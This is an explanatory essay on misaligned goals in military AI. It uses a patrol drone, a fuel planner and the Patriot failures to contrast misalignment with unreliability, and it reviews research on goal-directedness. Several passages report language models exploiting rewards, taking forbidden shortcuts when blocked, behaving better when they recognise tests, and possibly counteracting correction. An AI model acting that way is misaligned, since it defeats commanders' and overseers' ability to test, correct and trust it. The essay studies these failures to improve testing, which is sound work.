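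*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* explains that the reward can come from human ratings, another AI model's judgements or an automatic checker. A checker that runs tests on software is fast and hard to mislead with a pleasing style, but a program can pass the tests without working properly, much as the robotic arm passed the camera's test.

Pretraining gives a language model an advantage over the patrol drone. The model has read a great deal about what people want from a search of a strait, and an officer can tell it that boats on the navy's list don't count, a correction the drone had no way to receive. But the order then becomes a proxy for what the officer wants. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* compares a written instruction to a reward because the instruction conveys only part of what the user intends, leaving out some requirements, assumptions, and options the user considered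 and rejected. "Find every unknown ship by dawn" doesn't mention neutral waters. A human subordinate would probably ask about them, but an agent trained with rewards for finishing tasks and not for asking good questions has less reason to.

Faults can also spread further in a general-purpose model. The boat that circled the lagoon could do nothing else, but CNAS reports that a language model which learns to exploit its rewards in one kind of task can become more inclined to deception and sabotage in others. Researchers have found that they can prevent this spread by presenting such exploits as acceptable during training. The model still learns the exploits but doesn't pick up a general habit of breaking rules, and developers can then restrain the exploits with instructions when the model is in use. CNAS describes progress as uneven. Some 2025 models conspicuously exploited their rewards,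 while later models from the same companies were more capable and misbehaved less.

Training a model to behave as intended is harder for military work. Developers have often tried to make models helpful, honest and harmless, but CNAS points out that armed forces need systems that withhold information from people without clearance, deceive an enemy and support the use of force. Leading developers now write specifications that set out whose instructions take priority and which limits apply, and train their models to follow them. A military agent would have to learn to mislead the enemy but never its own commander. If every exercise clearly labels the two sides, the agent may instead learn to be honest with anyone who carries the right label, including an enemy who has copied it.

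## Why can a system pass reliability tests and still pursue the wrong objective?

Before a navy sends the patrol drone into a real strait, testers will measure how often it fails. Their methods come from reliability engineering, which was developed for machines whose parts jam, wear out or break. Engineers start with a *requirement*, which states what the system must do and under which conditions, for example "report each tracked ship's position to within 100 metres, in winds of up to 40 knots, for ten hours". They count any departure from the requirement as a failure. They estimate a failure rate for each part, combine these into a rate for the whole system, and judge the risk from that rate and the harm a failure would do. If the risk is too high, they add spare parts or monitors, or change the design so that it fails harmlessly.

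The acceptable failure rate depends on the job. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) give a common scale for safety functions. At the lowest level, a function may fail on 1% to 10% of the occasions when it is needed, and at the highest, on no more than 0.01%. They also distinguish *verification*, which checks that a system meets its specifications, from *validation*, which checks that it serves its purpose where people will use it. Both depend on someone's assumptions about the conditions there.

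### The faults of the Patriot

*Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, explains that the missile battery that failed to stop a Scud at Dhahran in 1991 had a fault in how it handled time. Its computer counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on, and converted that count into a decimal number to predict where a Scud would appear next. Each conversion lost a little precision because the computer could hold only 24 binary digits. The error grew in proportion to the running time. After 8 hours, the area the radar searched was off by about 55 metres. After 20 hours it was off by 137 metres, enough to lose the target. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and at 100 hours the error was 687 metres.

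The designers had expected the Patriot to fight aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours. Israeli crews recorded the drift in its clock, and the Army's project office had their data two weeks before the Scud attack on Dhahran. The office corrected the software and warned users about "very long run times" without telling them how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Switching the system off and on, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

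Reliability engineering handles this sort of fault well. The radar looked in the wrong place, and anyone with a recorder could measure the error. Engineers found the cause in the code and could compensate for it. A long enough test would have exposed the fault, and the Army later ran one.

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's software identified hostile missiles partly by their flight path and partly by their failure to answer an electronic request for identification. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide and were so broad that the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The aircraft's identification equipment didn't answer, most likely because of a power failure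 that the cockpit didn't display. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

The power failure was a breakdown, but in the classification the software applied the criteria its programmers had given it. It would have passed any test of whether it applied them correctly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot battalions had operated reliably. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But with some 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, there were millions of possible encounters with friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable mistake was likely to happen at least once.

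### Three thousand trials without a failure

Suppose the patrol drone flies 3,000 test missions and never fails. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the missions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Testers look for the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%$$

They can then state, with 95% confidence, that the drone fails on less than about 0.1% of missions. To show that it fails on less than 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 missions without a failure.

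The formula assumes that test missions resemble real ones. The fishing boats have their transponders on during every test mission. If they switch them off on 5% of real missions, and the drone always follows them when they do, it fails on at least 5% of real missions, which is fifty times the testers' upper bound. Flying 30,000 tests of the same kind would lower the bound tenfold but would not change the true failure rate.

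Which missions testers choose matters much more here than how many they run. If they could sample at random from the missions the drone will really fly, 59 would give them a 95% chance of encountering the silent fishing boats at least once. But they can't sample the missions of a future war. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argued in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM that simulators don't solve this problem, because they cover only what their designers thought of. Self-driving cars went through billions of simulated cases and still had accidents on real roads. Testers also can't try every possible case. Leveson cites an estimate that even a modest piece of automation, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, has $10^{40}$ possible states.

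A clean record can hide ordinary incompetence in the same way. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a military model's failures in unfamiliar conditions can be hard to detect because people can't reliably inspect the basis of its decisions. So the arithmetic alone can't distinguish a wrong objective from a breakdown. But the two tend to look different to the operator. A drone whose camera can't cope with fog sends back blurred pictures and patchy reports. The drone that follows fishing boats sends back sharp pictures of ships and a complete log, which give the operator much less reason to suspect anything.

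### Small errors over many steps

A system that plans fuel deliveries for a division might send forward too much or too little fuel with each decision, with a typical error of one tonne and both directions equally likely. Over many decisions, these errors partly cancel. If they are independent, the typical total error (the standard deviation of the sum) after $n$ decisions is $\sqrt{n}$ tonnes.

A second planner makes no random errors, but it learned during a shortage to favor a full depot. It holds back an extra 0.2 tonnes each time, so its total error is $0.2n$ tonnes.

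| Decisions | Typical total from random errors (tonnes) | Total from the steady lean (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 200 |

Anyone who judged the planners on single decisions would choose the second, but after 1,000 decisions it has kept 200 tonnes from the units that needed it.

A real system would probably have both random errors and a lean, which makes the lean harder to see. Suppose the random errors follow a bell curve and a test fails any decision that is more than three tonnes out. A planner with random errors alone fails 0.27% of the time, and adding the lean raises this only to 0.32%. Pass-or-fail scoring discards the direction of each error. If the testers kept the direction and averaged the errors over 100 decisions, the lean would be about twice the uncertainty in the average, enough to make them look again. But they would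 have to think of adding up the fuel in the depot, and when nobody knows a system's learned objective, choosing what to add up is partly guesswork.

Steady growth in an error doesn't prove that a system has an objective. The Patriot's clock error grew by nearly seven metres an hour, though the clock had no objective. The system's response to a correction is a better clue. Restarting the Patriot removed the accumulated error, which then built up again at the same slow rate. Suppose a supply officer notices the 20 tonnes and sends them forward. If the planner has merely been rounding its figures the wrong way, it will need another 100 decisions to build up the same surplus. But a planner that aims for a full depot will treat the correction as a shortfall and may order the fuel back within a few deliveries.

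Random errors don't always cancel. The square-root rule holds only if they are independent, and in a long task later steps often build on earlier ones. Khlaaf and West describe how armed forces feed one AI system's output into another, so that an error in translating an intercepted message can affect the choice of target and then the assessment of the strike. An unreliable system can therefore accumulate large errors over a long task even without a wrong objective.

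### Two copies of one mistake

Engineers usually protect against breakdowns by adding a spare. If each of two units fails on 1% of missions, and their failures are independent, both fail on $0.01\times0.01=0.0001$, or 0.01%, of missions. A second radio with its own battery and antenna comes fairly close to failing independently of the first.

A second drone running the same software gives no protection against this fault. If silent fishing boats appear on 1% of missions, both drones follow them on that same 1%. The second drone may do some harm, because an officer who receives two matching reports of an "unknown" ship will naturally take the second report as confirmation of the first.

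Even a partial link between the units removes much of the benefit of redundancy. If a tenth of each unit's failures have a cause that affects both, the units fail together on about 0.11% of missions, roughly eleven times as often as independent units would. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure and have ways to allow for it. But Leveson complains that most probabilistic safety assessments still cover only random hardware failures and treat them as independent. A later column in Communications of the ACM adds that software links the parts of a system in unexpected ways, which further undermines the assumption of independence.

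CNAS warns that if one model or family of models dominates across a defence establishment, misalignment in it could become a single point of failure, so agencies should consider buying from at least two independent developers. The same applies when one model is used to check another's work. This is sensible advice, but using different developers isn't enough if their systems learn from the same flawed training environment. If two companies train their drones in the navy's own simulator, where every unknown ship is silent, both may end up with drones that pursue silent ships rather than unknown ones.

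Spares can also introduce dangers. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) give an example in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that had been added as an extra safety feature broke off in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

### Is misalignment really different from unreliability?

CNAS distinguishes misalignment from unreliability in three ways. Misalignment can get worse as a system becomes more capable, it can go undetected during development, and its errors are more likely to compound.

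The claim about capability depends on how much harm the wrong missions do. Let $q$ be the share of missions on which the learned and intended objectives separate, and let $s$ be the system's skill, which helps it equally on all missions. If full skill would bring a gain $g$ on a right mission and a harm $h$ on a wrong one, the average value of a mission is

$$V=s\,[(1-q)g-qh].$$

More skill makes things worse only if $qh$ is larger than $(1-q)g$. With $q$ at 5%, the harm $h$ has to be more than 19 times the gain $g$. A navy whose drone occasionally wastes a flight on fishing boats should still want a more skilled drone. For a weapon that might shoot down a friendly crew, the harm could easily be more than 19 times the gain.

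The formula also holds $q$ fixed while skill improves. That is reasonable for the patrol drone, because a better camera won't change what it looks for, but less so for language models, because a more capable model may also understand its instructions better. CNAS itself reports that some later models were both more capable and better behaved. A more capable system pursues whatever objective it has more effectively, but each new generation of systems won't necessarily be more dangerous than the last.

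Tests can miss ordinary faults as well as wrong objectives. A few hours of testing would not have stopped anyone from fielding the Patriot with its clock error, and Army officials assumed that no American crew would run the system long enough for the error to matter. But the error was noticeable before it made the system fail. After 8 hours, the Patriot's aim had shifted by a fifth of the radar's search window, and the Israelis noticed while the battery could still track a Scud. The patrol drone shows no such sign, because it does exactly what the navy wants until the first fishing boat goes silent. CNAS adds that models may behave better when they recognise a test, which makes a good result harder to interpret.

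Looking at how the system was trained can still reveal the fault when test results don't. CNAS advises buyers of high-stakes systems to find out what happened in training as well as test outputs. An officer who learned that every unknown ship in the simulator had its transponder off could predict the trouble with the fishing boats before the drone had flown.

Compounding is the weakest way to distinguish misalignment from unreliability, because the errors from a faulty clock or a chain of mistranslations can also compound. The part of the claim about correction still holds. CNAS expects a misaligned system to be more likely to counteract attempts to correct it. The fuel planner shows how this could happen without awareness or resentment, because the planner keeps aiming for a full depot and the officer's correction is another obstacle to that goal.

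### What safety engineers already look for

Many safety engineers would find little of this new. Leveson has argued for decades that reliability and safety are different properties. In her column's example, a gun is equally reliable whether someone fires it in an empty desert or a crowded shopping mall. Her account of software accidents fits the Tornado very well. She reports that virtually all of them came from unsafe requirements, and that testing can show only whether software meets its requirements, not whether the requirements are any good.

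Her evidence is the hundreds of accident reports she has read. She writes that none involved a faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe, but this claim depends heavily on what counts as "complete". The Patriot's clock fault looks like a plain programming error. It counts as a flawed requirement only if the designers should have required accurate tracking after 100 hours. Under a strict enough definition of completeness, almost any software fault will count as a missing requirement.

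*STPA Handbook* explains that Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for breakdowns, but also for accidents caused by unsafe interactions among parts, even when no part has failed. Thomas (2024) illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs unfolded during the descent, as planned. Sensors in the feet picked up the vibration and sent a brief signal to the computer, as they should. The computer then shut down the engines, as it was designed to do on receiving that signal, and the spacecraft fell to the surface and was destroyed.

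An analyst first identifies the losses that must not happen and the dangerous situations that could lead to them. The analyst then maps who or what controls each part of the system, including the people, and what feedback each controller receives. For each controller, the analyst asks how an action could cause harm if the controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it too early or too late, or stops too soon. The answers become constraints that the design must enforce.

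McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, applied Leveson's approach to the Tornado. McCarthy's constraints include a backup way to identify aircraft and a way to call off an engagement after launch. Either might have saved the crew. But McCarthy already had the official inquiry's findings, so the thesis shows only that the method can organise an explanation of the accident, and leaves open whether it would have predicted it.

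An analyst can try the method on the patrol drone. The navy lists "an enemy vessel passes through the strait undetected" as a loss. The drone could contribute to it by failing to report a vessel, or by leaving an area too soon because something else attracted it. An analyst who asks why the drone might ignore a vessel should eventually consider that the vessel could be broadcasting a false identity. The resulting constraints might be that a second sensor must confirm any identity a ship broadcasts, and that some flights must follow a search pattern the drone can't change.

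The fixed search pattern limits the damage whether the drone prefers silent ships, has a bad camera or has been tricked, so nobody has to discover the learned objective first. Dulac and colleagues make a similar point about lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without predicting every way a ship might sink. This is the best argument for treating wrong objectives as part of ordinary safety engineering. Looking for dangerous actions may be more practical than working out what objective a neural network has learned.

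It works less well when the analyst has to examine the objective itself. The inquiry into the Tornado shootdown could read the Patriot's criteria and conclude that they should have been tighter. The navy's corrected requirement is sound, but no document records what the drone learned. The later column in Communications of the ACM asks how anyone will assure that an AI component implements its safety requirements, but does not answer.

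### Does talk of alignment weaken older standards?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that existing methods suffice, and that the vocabulary of alignment is displacing them and lowering the standard that military systems must meet. Their main example is the *safety case*, traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one defined environment. AI companies have borrowed the term for arguments that a model won't try to undermine its developer's safety measures or cause a catastrophe. Khlaaf and West object that these arguments lack numerical thresholds and clear definitions. An official who recognises the term may approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

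They compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no certificate for vehicles in general. The comparison is persuasive. A navy can't learn how a model will treat fishing boats in one strait from the developer's assurance that the model is aligned. If the navy accepts that assurance in place of sea trials, it loses the useful evidence those trials would have provided.

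Their account of intent is less consistent. In one passage they limit safety-critical risk to failures that arise while a system tries to meet its intent, "and not the intent itself". Elsewhere they define safety as preventing harm to the surroundings, "including due to the system intent itself". The drone with the wrong objective would fall outside safety engineering under the narrower definition. The wider one includes it, so engineers need a way to describe objectives that nobody specified, which is most of what "misalignment" means in the CNAS paper. CNAS also asks agencies to treat alignment as a distinct problem alongside reliability.

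Khlaaf and West also disagree with Leveson about quantifying risk. Khlaaf and West want a democratic process to settle how much risk is tolerable, and then want engineers to show that a system stays within quantitative limits. Leveson thinks engineers should stop pretending that probabilistic estimates of safety have anything to do with reality. The example of the silent fishing boats gives her view considerable support, since the drone could meet a 0.1% failure limit in trials and still fail on 5% of missions. But a limit is still useful once engineers have used a hazard analysis to choose the test conditions, because without one a navy could document the problem with the fishing boats and field the drone anyway.

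How much these methods catch depends on the fault.

| Fault | Reliability tests under expected conditions | Hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot clock, 1991 | Miss it unless a test runs for many hours | Catches it if someone asks how long crews will run the system |
| Patriot criteria, 2003 | Miss it, because the software met its criteria | Can catch it by requiring a second means of identification |
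| Drone that shadows a ferry for points | Miss it if testers count the same points | Catches it if the navy lists an undetected ship as a loss |
| Drone that follows silent boats | Miss it if every listed boat transmits | Can limit the damage without finding the learned objective |
| Planner that hoards fuel | Barely register it | Catches it only with a limit on the running total |

For a system with few possible actions, a thorough hazard analysis probably addresses most of the danger. The patrol drone can fly, look and report, and an analyst can examine how each action might do harm. Reliability tests alone address much less, because most of the faults in the table occur while the system is still doing what the testers measured.

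A language-model agent with access to a military network is harder to analyze because it can write programs, send messages and change records in more combinations than anyone can list in advance. It could hold back access rights or computing time in small amounts that are each harmless, as the planner does with 0.2 tonnes. Engineers can restrict what the agent can reach, which leaves fewer actions to analyze and limits what it can do with a wrong objective. But much of an agent's military value comes from broad access, and CNAS expects pressure to relax such restrictions as systems improve. Each time a commander grants more access, the analyst has more actions to consider and more reason to find out what the agent has learned to pursue.

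## When does it help to describe a system as having goals?

When the fuel planner keeps refilling the depot, an officer needs to predict what it will do next week. Describing the planner as wanting a full depot may help. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such a description assumes nothing about the system's real nature. A good prediction also doesn't settle who is to blame for the missing fuel.

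### Three ways to predict a machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. In the *physical stance*, the observer works from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the *design stance*, the observer assumes that it will work as designed. In the *intentional stance*, the observer treats it "as if it were a rational agent", works out what such an agent would believe and want in its position, and expects it to act accordingly.

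| | Physical stance | Design stance | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Weight pushes down a plate, which releases a striker | It explodes when someone steps on it, unless it is a dud | It wants to kill enemy soldiers |
| Heat-seeking missile | Infrared light reaches a sensor, and motors move the fins | It steers towards the strongest heat source in view | It wants to hit the aircraft |
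| Agentic supply planner | Processors carry out billions of multiplications | It produces a plan that carries out the order | It wants a full depot and believes that a convoy is due on Thursday |

Taking the intentional stance toward a land mine leads to wrong predictions. Someone who treated the mine as having the goal of killing enemy soldiers would expect it to spare a farmer ten years after the war, but it can still kill the farmer.

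The intentional stance predicts the missile's behavior fairly well. An observer who thinks the missile wants to hit the aircraft will correctly expect it to turn when the pilot turns, but may wrongly expect it to ignore a burning flare. An engineer with the documentation can use the design stance to predict both responses correctly. Dennett's own borderline case was the thermostat. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explains that "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it.

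The planner is different because nobody can predict what it will do by following the multiplications. Orseau and colleagues make this point with a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its play well.

People can still take the design stance toward the planner, and those who call it a tool usually do. They predict its behavior from the manual and explain any departure as a breakdown. This works as long as training produced what the manual describes. If training produced a planner that fills depots, predictions from the manual will be wrong. Predictions from the intentional stance will also be wrong if the observer assumes the planner has the commander's goal. Describing the planner as having goals helps only if the observer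 considers goals that nobody ordered.

### Comparing a goal with a fixed rule

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation like the one Langosco's group used to identify goal misgeneralisation. Orseau's calculation compares the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a *device* that follows a fixed rule with its probability if the system is an *agent* that seeks some goal.

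Let $G$ be the description "the planner aims for a full depot" and $R$ the description "the planner holds back 0.2 tonnes at each decision". Bayes' rule gives the probability of $G$ after an observer has seen the evidence $E$:

$$P(G\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid G)\,P(G)}{P(E\mid G)\,P(G)+P(E\mid R)\,P(R)}$$

Suppose a tester considers only these two descriptions and gives the goal a prior probability of 0.2, because most depot software follows fixed rules. On three separate occasions the tester sends the surplus fuel forward, and each time the planner refills the depot within a few deliveries. If the planner aims for a full depot, the chance of a quick refill is 0.9. If it follows the fixed rule, the chance is only 0.15, since a quick refill would need a coincidence such as a sudden drop in demand. Each observation is therefore six times likelier under the goal description, and

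$$P(G\mid E)=\frac{0.9^3\times0.2}{0.9^3\times0.2+0.15^3\times0.8}\approx0.98$$

A more sceptical tester who started at 0.02 would end at about 0.82. The multiplication is also valid only if the three observations are independent. If all three refills happened in one quiet week, a single drop in demand could explain them all. They would then count as little more than one observation and would raise the probability from 0.2 to only about 0.6.

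Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They compared two kinds of description. A device description was a table that set the next move according to the last move and whatever lay directly ahead. An agent description had the triangle heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times more likely under the device description than under the agent description. When it went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times more likely under the agent description. The agent description also fit much better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, so a system can take an inefficient route and still clearly be heading for a goal.

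The result depends on which goals the observer thought to include. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description scored higher until the researchers allowed for agents that change goals, after which the agent description scored much higher.

A navy could apply this method to flight logs without access to the drone's software, and an analyst could apply it to radar tracks of an enemy's drones. The method could show that the patrol drone is steadily seeking something. But it could not show whether the goal is "find unknown ships" or "find silent ships", because both make the drone's path equally likely on every exercise flight. The likelihood ratio between them is still 1 after 3,000 flights.

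### Changing what the actions achieve

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this causal test, because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe. The paper uses this example to object to the method of Orseau and colleagues, since an observer who only watches the rock might conclude that its goal is to stop the water.

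Their example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slides the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70,$$

and if it chooses left, 0.30. Now the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, and gives it enough trials to learn this. Choosing left now brings the cheese with probability 0.70. A mouse that is after the cheese will switch to left, while one with a fixed habit of going right will keep doing so and get the cheese 30% of the time.

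Kenton and colleagues can also distinguish what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means to something else. If the experimenter makes the cheese appear regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop adjusting to the ice. A mouse that still adjusts must value something about the square itself.

An ordinary thermostat is not an agent by this test. If someone replaced its heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most reinforcement-learning programs the same way, because a trained policy usually stays fixed until someone retrains it. To test the patrol drone, engineers would therefore have to change the simulator and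 train a new copy, and the result would be evidence about the training process as much as the drone. A language-model planner is easier to test because it can read about a change and respond during the task.

Such a test might use a planner that earns a point for every delivery receipt in a file. Normally it sends lorries up the north road, and the receiving units sign the receipts. Testers could then change the situation in steps.

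1. They close the north road but leave a slower southern road open. A planner with a fixed rule keeps sending lorries north. One that seeks deliveries, or receipts, switches to the south.
2. They close both roads and leave the receipt file open to editing. A planner that seeks deliveries reports that it can't make any. One that seeks receipts may write them itself.
3. They keep the roads closed and tell the planner that points now come from the units' fuel gauges. If it stops writing receipts, they were a means to the points. If it continues, it may value receipts in themselves or may only be repeating a habit. To find out, the testers can move the file and see whether the planner searches for it.

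*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking money from another team's budget. Each model attempted eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. When the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, that rose to 37 of 210.

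In another pair of versions, where the rules allowed the shortcut, the models took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it no longer helped with the task. Emphasising that success was critical made no difference. The models' behaviour therefore depended on what the shortcut achieved, which is what the causal test is meant to detect.

Still, the models did not take the forbidden shortcut in 173 of the 210 blocked runs. Anyone who assumed they wanted only to finish the task would have predicted most of those runs badly, and would have done better to assume they wanted to finish it within the rules. Two of the ten models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts across all versions, and two others took none, so a defence ministry would have to run such a test on the particular model it meant to buy. The result would show how that model responds to the blocked routes the testers built, but not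 how it responds to obstacles they didn't anticipate.

### How strongly do language models pursue goals?

The intentional stance seems to become more useful as models improve. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that describing highly capable models as having beliefs predicts their behaviour well, which was not generally true of early models. But the experiments covered only single decisions, whereas a military planner makes hundreds that depend on one another.

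Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how hard a model tries from how able it is. They first measured its ability on small subtasks and calculated the result $R_c$ it would get on a larger task if it used that ability fully. With $R$ for its actual average result and $R_0$ for the result of random choices, its goal-directedness is

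$$GD=\frac{R-R_0}{R_c-R_0}$$

In one task, a model had to measure blocks with an inaccurate ruler and then build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It would score 2/3 if it built a 17 cm tower when random choices would give 15 cm and full use of its ability would give 18 cm.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the method still applies.

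The score covers only the goal in the instructions, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A planner that hoards fuel and one that makes little effort would both score low on supplying the units. A tester could conclude from a low score that the planner isn't using its full ability to supply the units, but would need another experiment to find out whether it is pursuing a goal of its own.

A model may also pursue its instructions too persistently. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer, using tasks that were unsafe, ambiguous or impossible, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte disk partition. On average, the agents showed an intention to carry on regardless in 80.8% of cases. This conflicts less with the block-stacking results than it might seem to, because Everitt and colleagues measured effort on a sensible task, whereas the computer tasks required the agent to notice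 that it should stop. A planner could have both faults, taking too few measurements of a depot's fuel and still sending lorries towards a bridge that no longer exists.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square on grids written as text. They then trained separate programs, called *probes*, to work out from the model's internal activity where it placed itself, the walls and the goal. The resulting maps had only about 70–75% of squares correct, but on average 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched its map. Many of its mistakes therefore came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a failure to aim for the goal.

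This could separate two explanations for the patrol drone's behavior that look the same from outside. If the drone flies to a listed fishing boat, it may have misidentified the boat, or it may have identified it correctly and gone there because the boat was silent. The navy would fix the first fault with a better camera and the second with different training. But to use probes, the navy would need access to the drone's internal activity, which a supplier might refuse. A probe also shows only that information is present. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity at single layers of their model, its moves didn't change, so they could not confirm that the model was acting on the map they had decoded.

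### Too many goals fit the same behaviour

Whatever a drone does, an observer can say that its goal was to do exactly that. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better a goal predicts its choices than guessing does. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. But any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of making those choices, even though that goal predicts nothing new. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only goals about outcomes, such as who gets the cheese, and they note that the score then depends on which outcomes the researcher chose to measure.

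Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. An observer can always divide a goal more finely, and each version may fit everything the mouse has done so far. Looking inside a system may not help, because different internal arrangements can produce the same behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. They then tried to train another program to tell from a network's settings which task it had learned, but the program did no better than chance. Arghal and colleagues had more success using a model's activity while it worked, but they already knew the goal and were looking only for its position.

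The objection is sound, as the patrol drone's unknown and silent ships show. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict what an agent will do in new surroundings from its past behaviour alone, even if an internal model of the world guides that behaviour.

But a navy can test its drone without knowing which description of it is true. It needs to know whether two descriptions that predict the same behavior in peacetime predict that the drone would go to different ships in a war, and it can arrange a flight for which the predictions differ. One listed boat with its transponder off would be enough for that test. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves recommend watching systems in realistic simulations without trying to define their goals. Someone still has to decide what to include in the simulation, and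 a list of goals the drone might have learned is a good source of ideas.

### Goal pursuit or imitation?

Language models learn from text full of characters who pursue goals, so they can appear to pursue a goal without having one. Arghal and colleagues put a key but no door on some of their grids, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. They suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress from writing about games. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that changing the context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

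A planner that reads "the garrison is under siege" might hoard fuel because besieged commanders in books do so. Another might hoard it because it has learned to value a full depot. The units at the front would run out just as quickly in either case, but the remedy would differ. Rewording the order might stop the first planner, while the second would probably need retraining. Testers can tell the two causes apart by removing the word "siege" without changing the fuel situation, and then changing the fuel situation without changing the words.

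A trial of a system meant to search from dusk to dawn should also last that long, because agents can drift from their assigned goals during long tasks. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of this drift, found that every agent it tested drifted more when a long task required it to adapt. One influence was a growing tendency to continue patterns from earlier in the task. In a twenty-minute trial, an agent might look for launchers wherever the evidence points. After six hours of searching roads, it may search another road mainly because it has just searched so many.

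## Which descriptions of military AI predict that its goals may diverge?

People test a system for a wrong goal only if they suspect one, and what they suspect depends partly on what they think the system is. Lawyers have already faced this problem. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (Crootof, 2018) shows how a comparison can settle a legal question in advance. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. An autonomous weapon is lawful if it counts as a weapon, because a commander can use it in ways that respect the distinction, but it fails the test if it counts as a combatant, because nobody can yet expect it to tell soldiers from civilians by itself. Crootof finds that both sides of the debate over banning such weapons switch between the two comparisons, and admits to having done the same.

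Suppose an officer finds 200 tonnes of fuel in a depot while the units at the front are running short. The AI planner that put it there learned during a shortage to favour a full depot, but the officer doesn't know this. The officer might think of the planner as a tool, a general technology like electricity, a trained animal, a subordinate, a hired agent or an optimiser of a score. The description the officer uses affects where they look for the cause.

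### A tool, and the objection from mines

An officer who thinks of the planner as a tool will look for a wrong setting, bad data or a coding fault, and will call the supplier if none turns up. The officer won't question the planner's purpose, having stated it in the order.

For a narrow system, it is usually right to ask about reliability rather than goals. In an emergency, software in South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock on to a fixed target without the operator. Its developers trained the software on more than 800,000 images. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) calculates that these would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, and questions whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. That question is about reliability, and speculating about the missile's goals would not help answer it.

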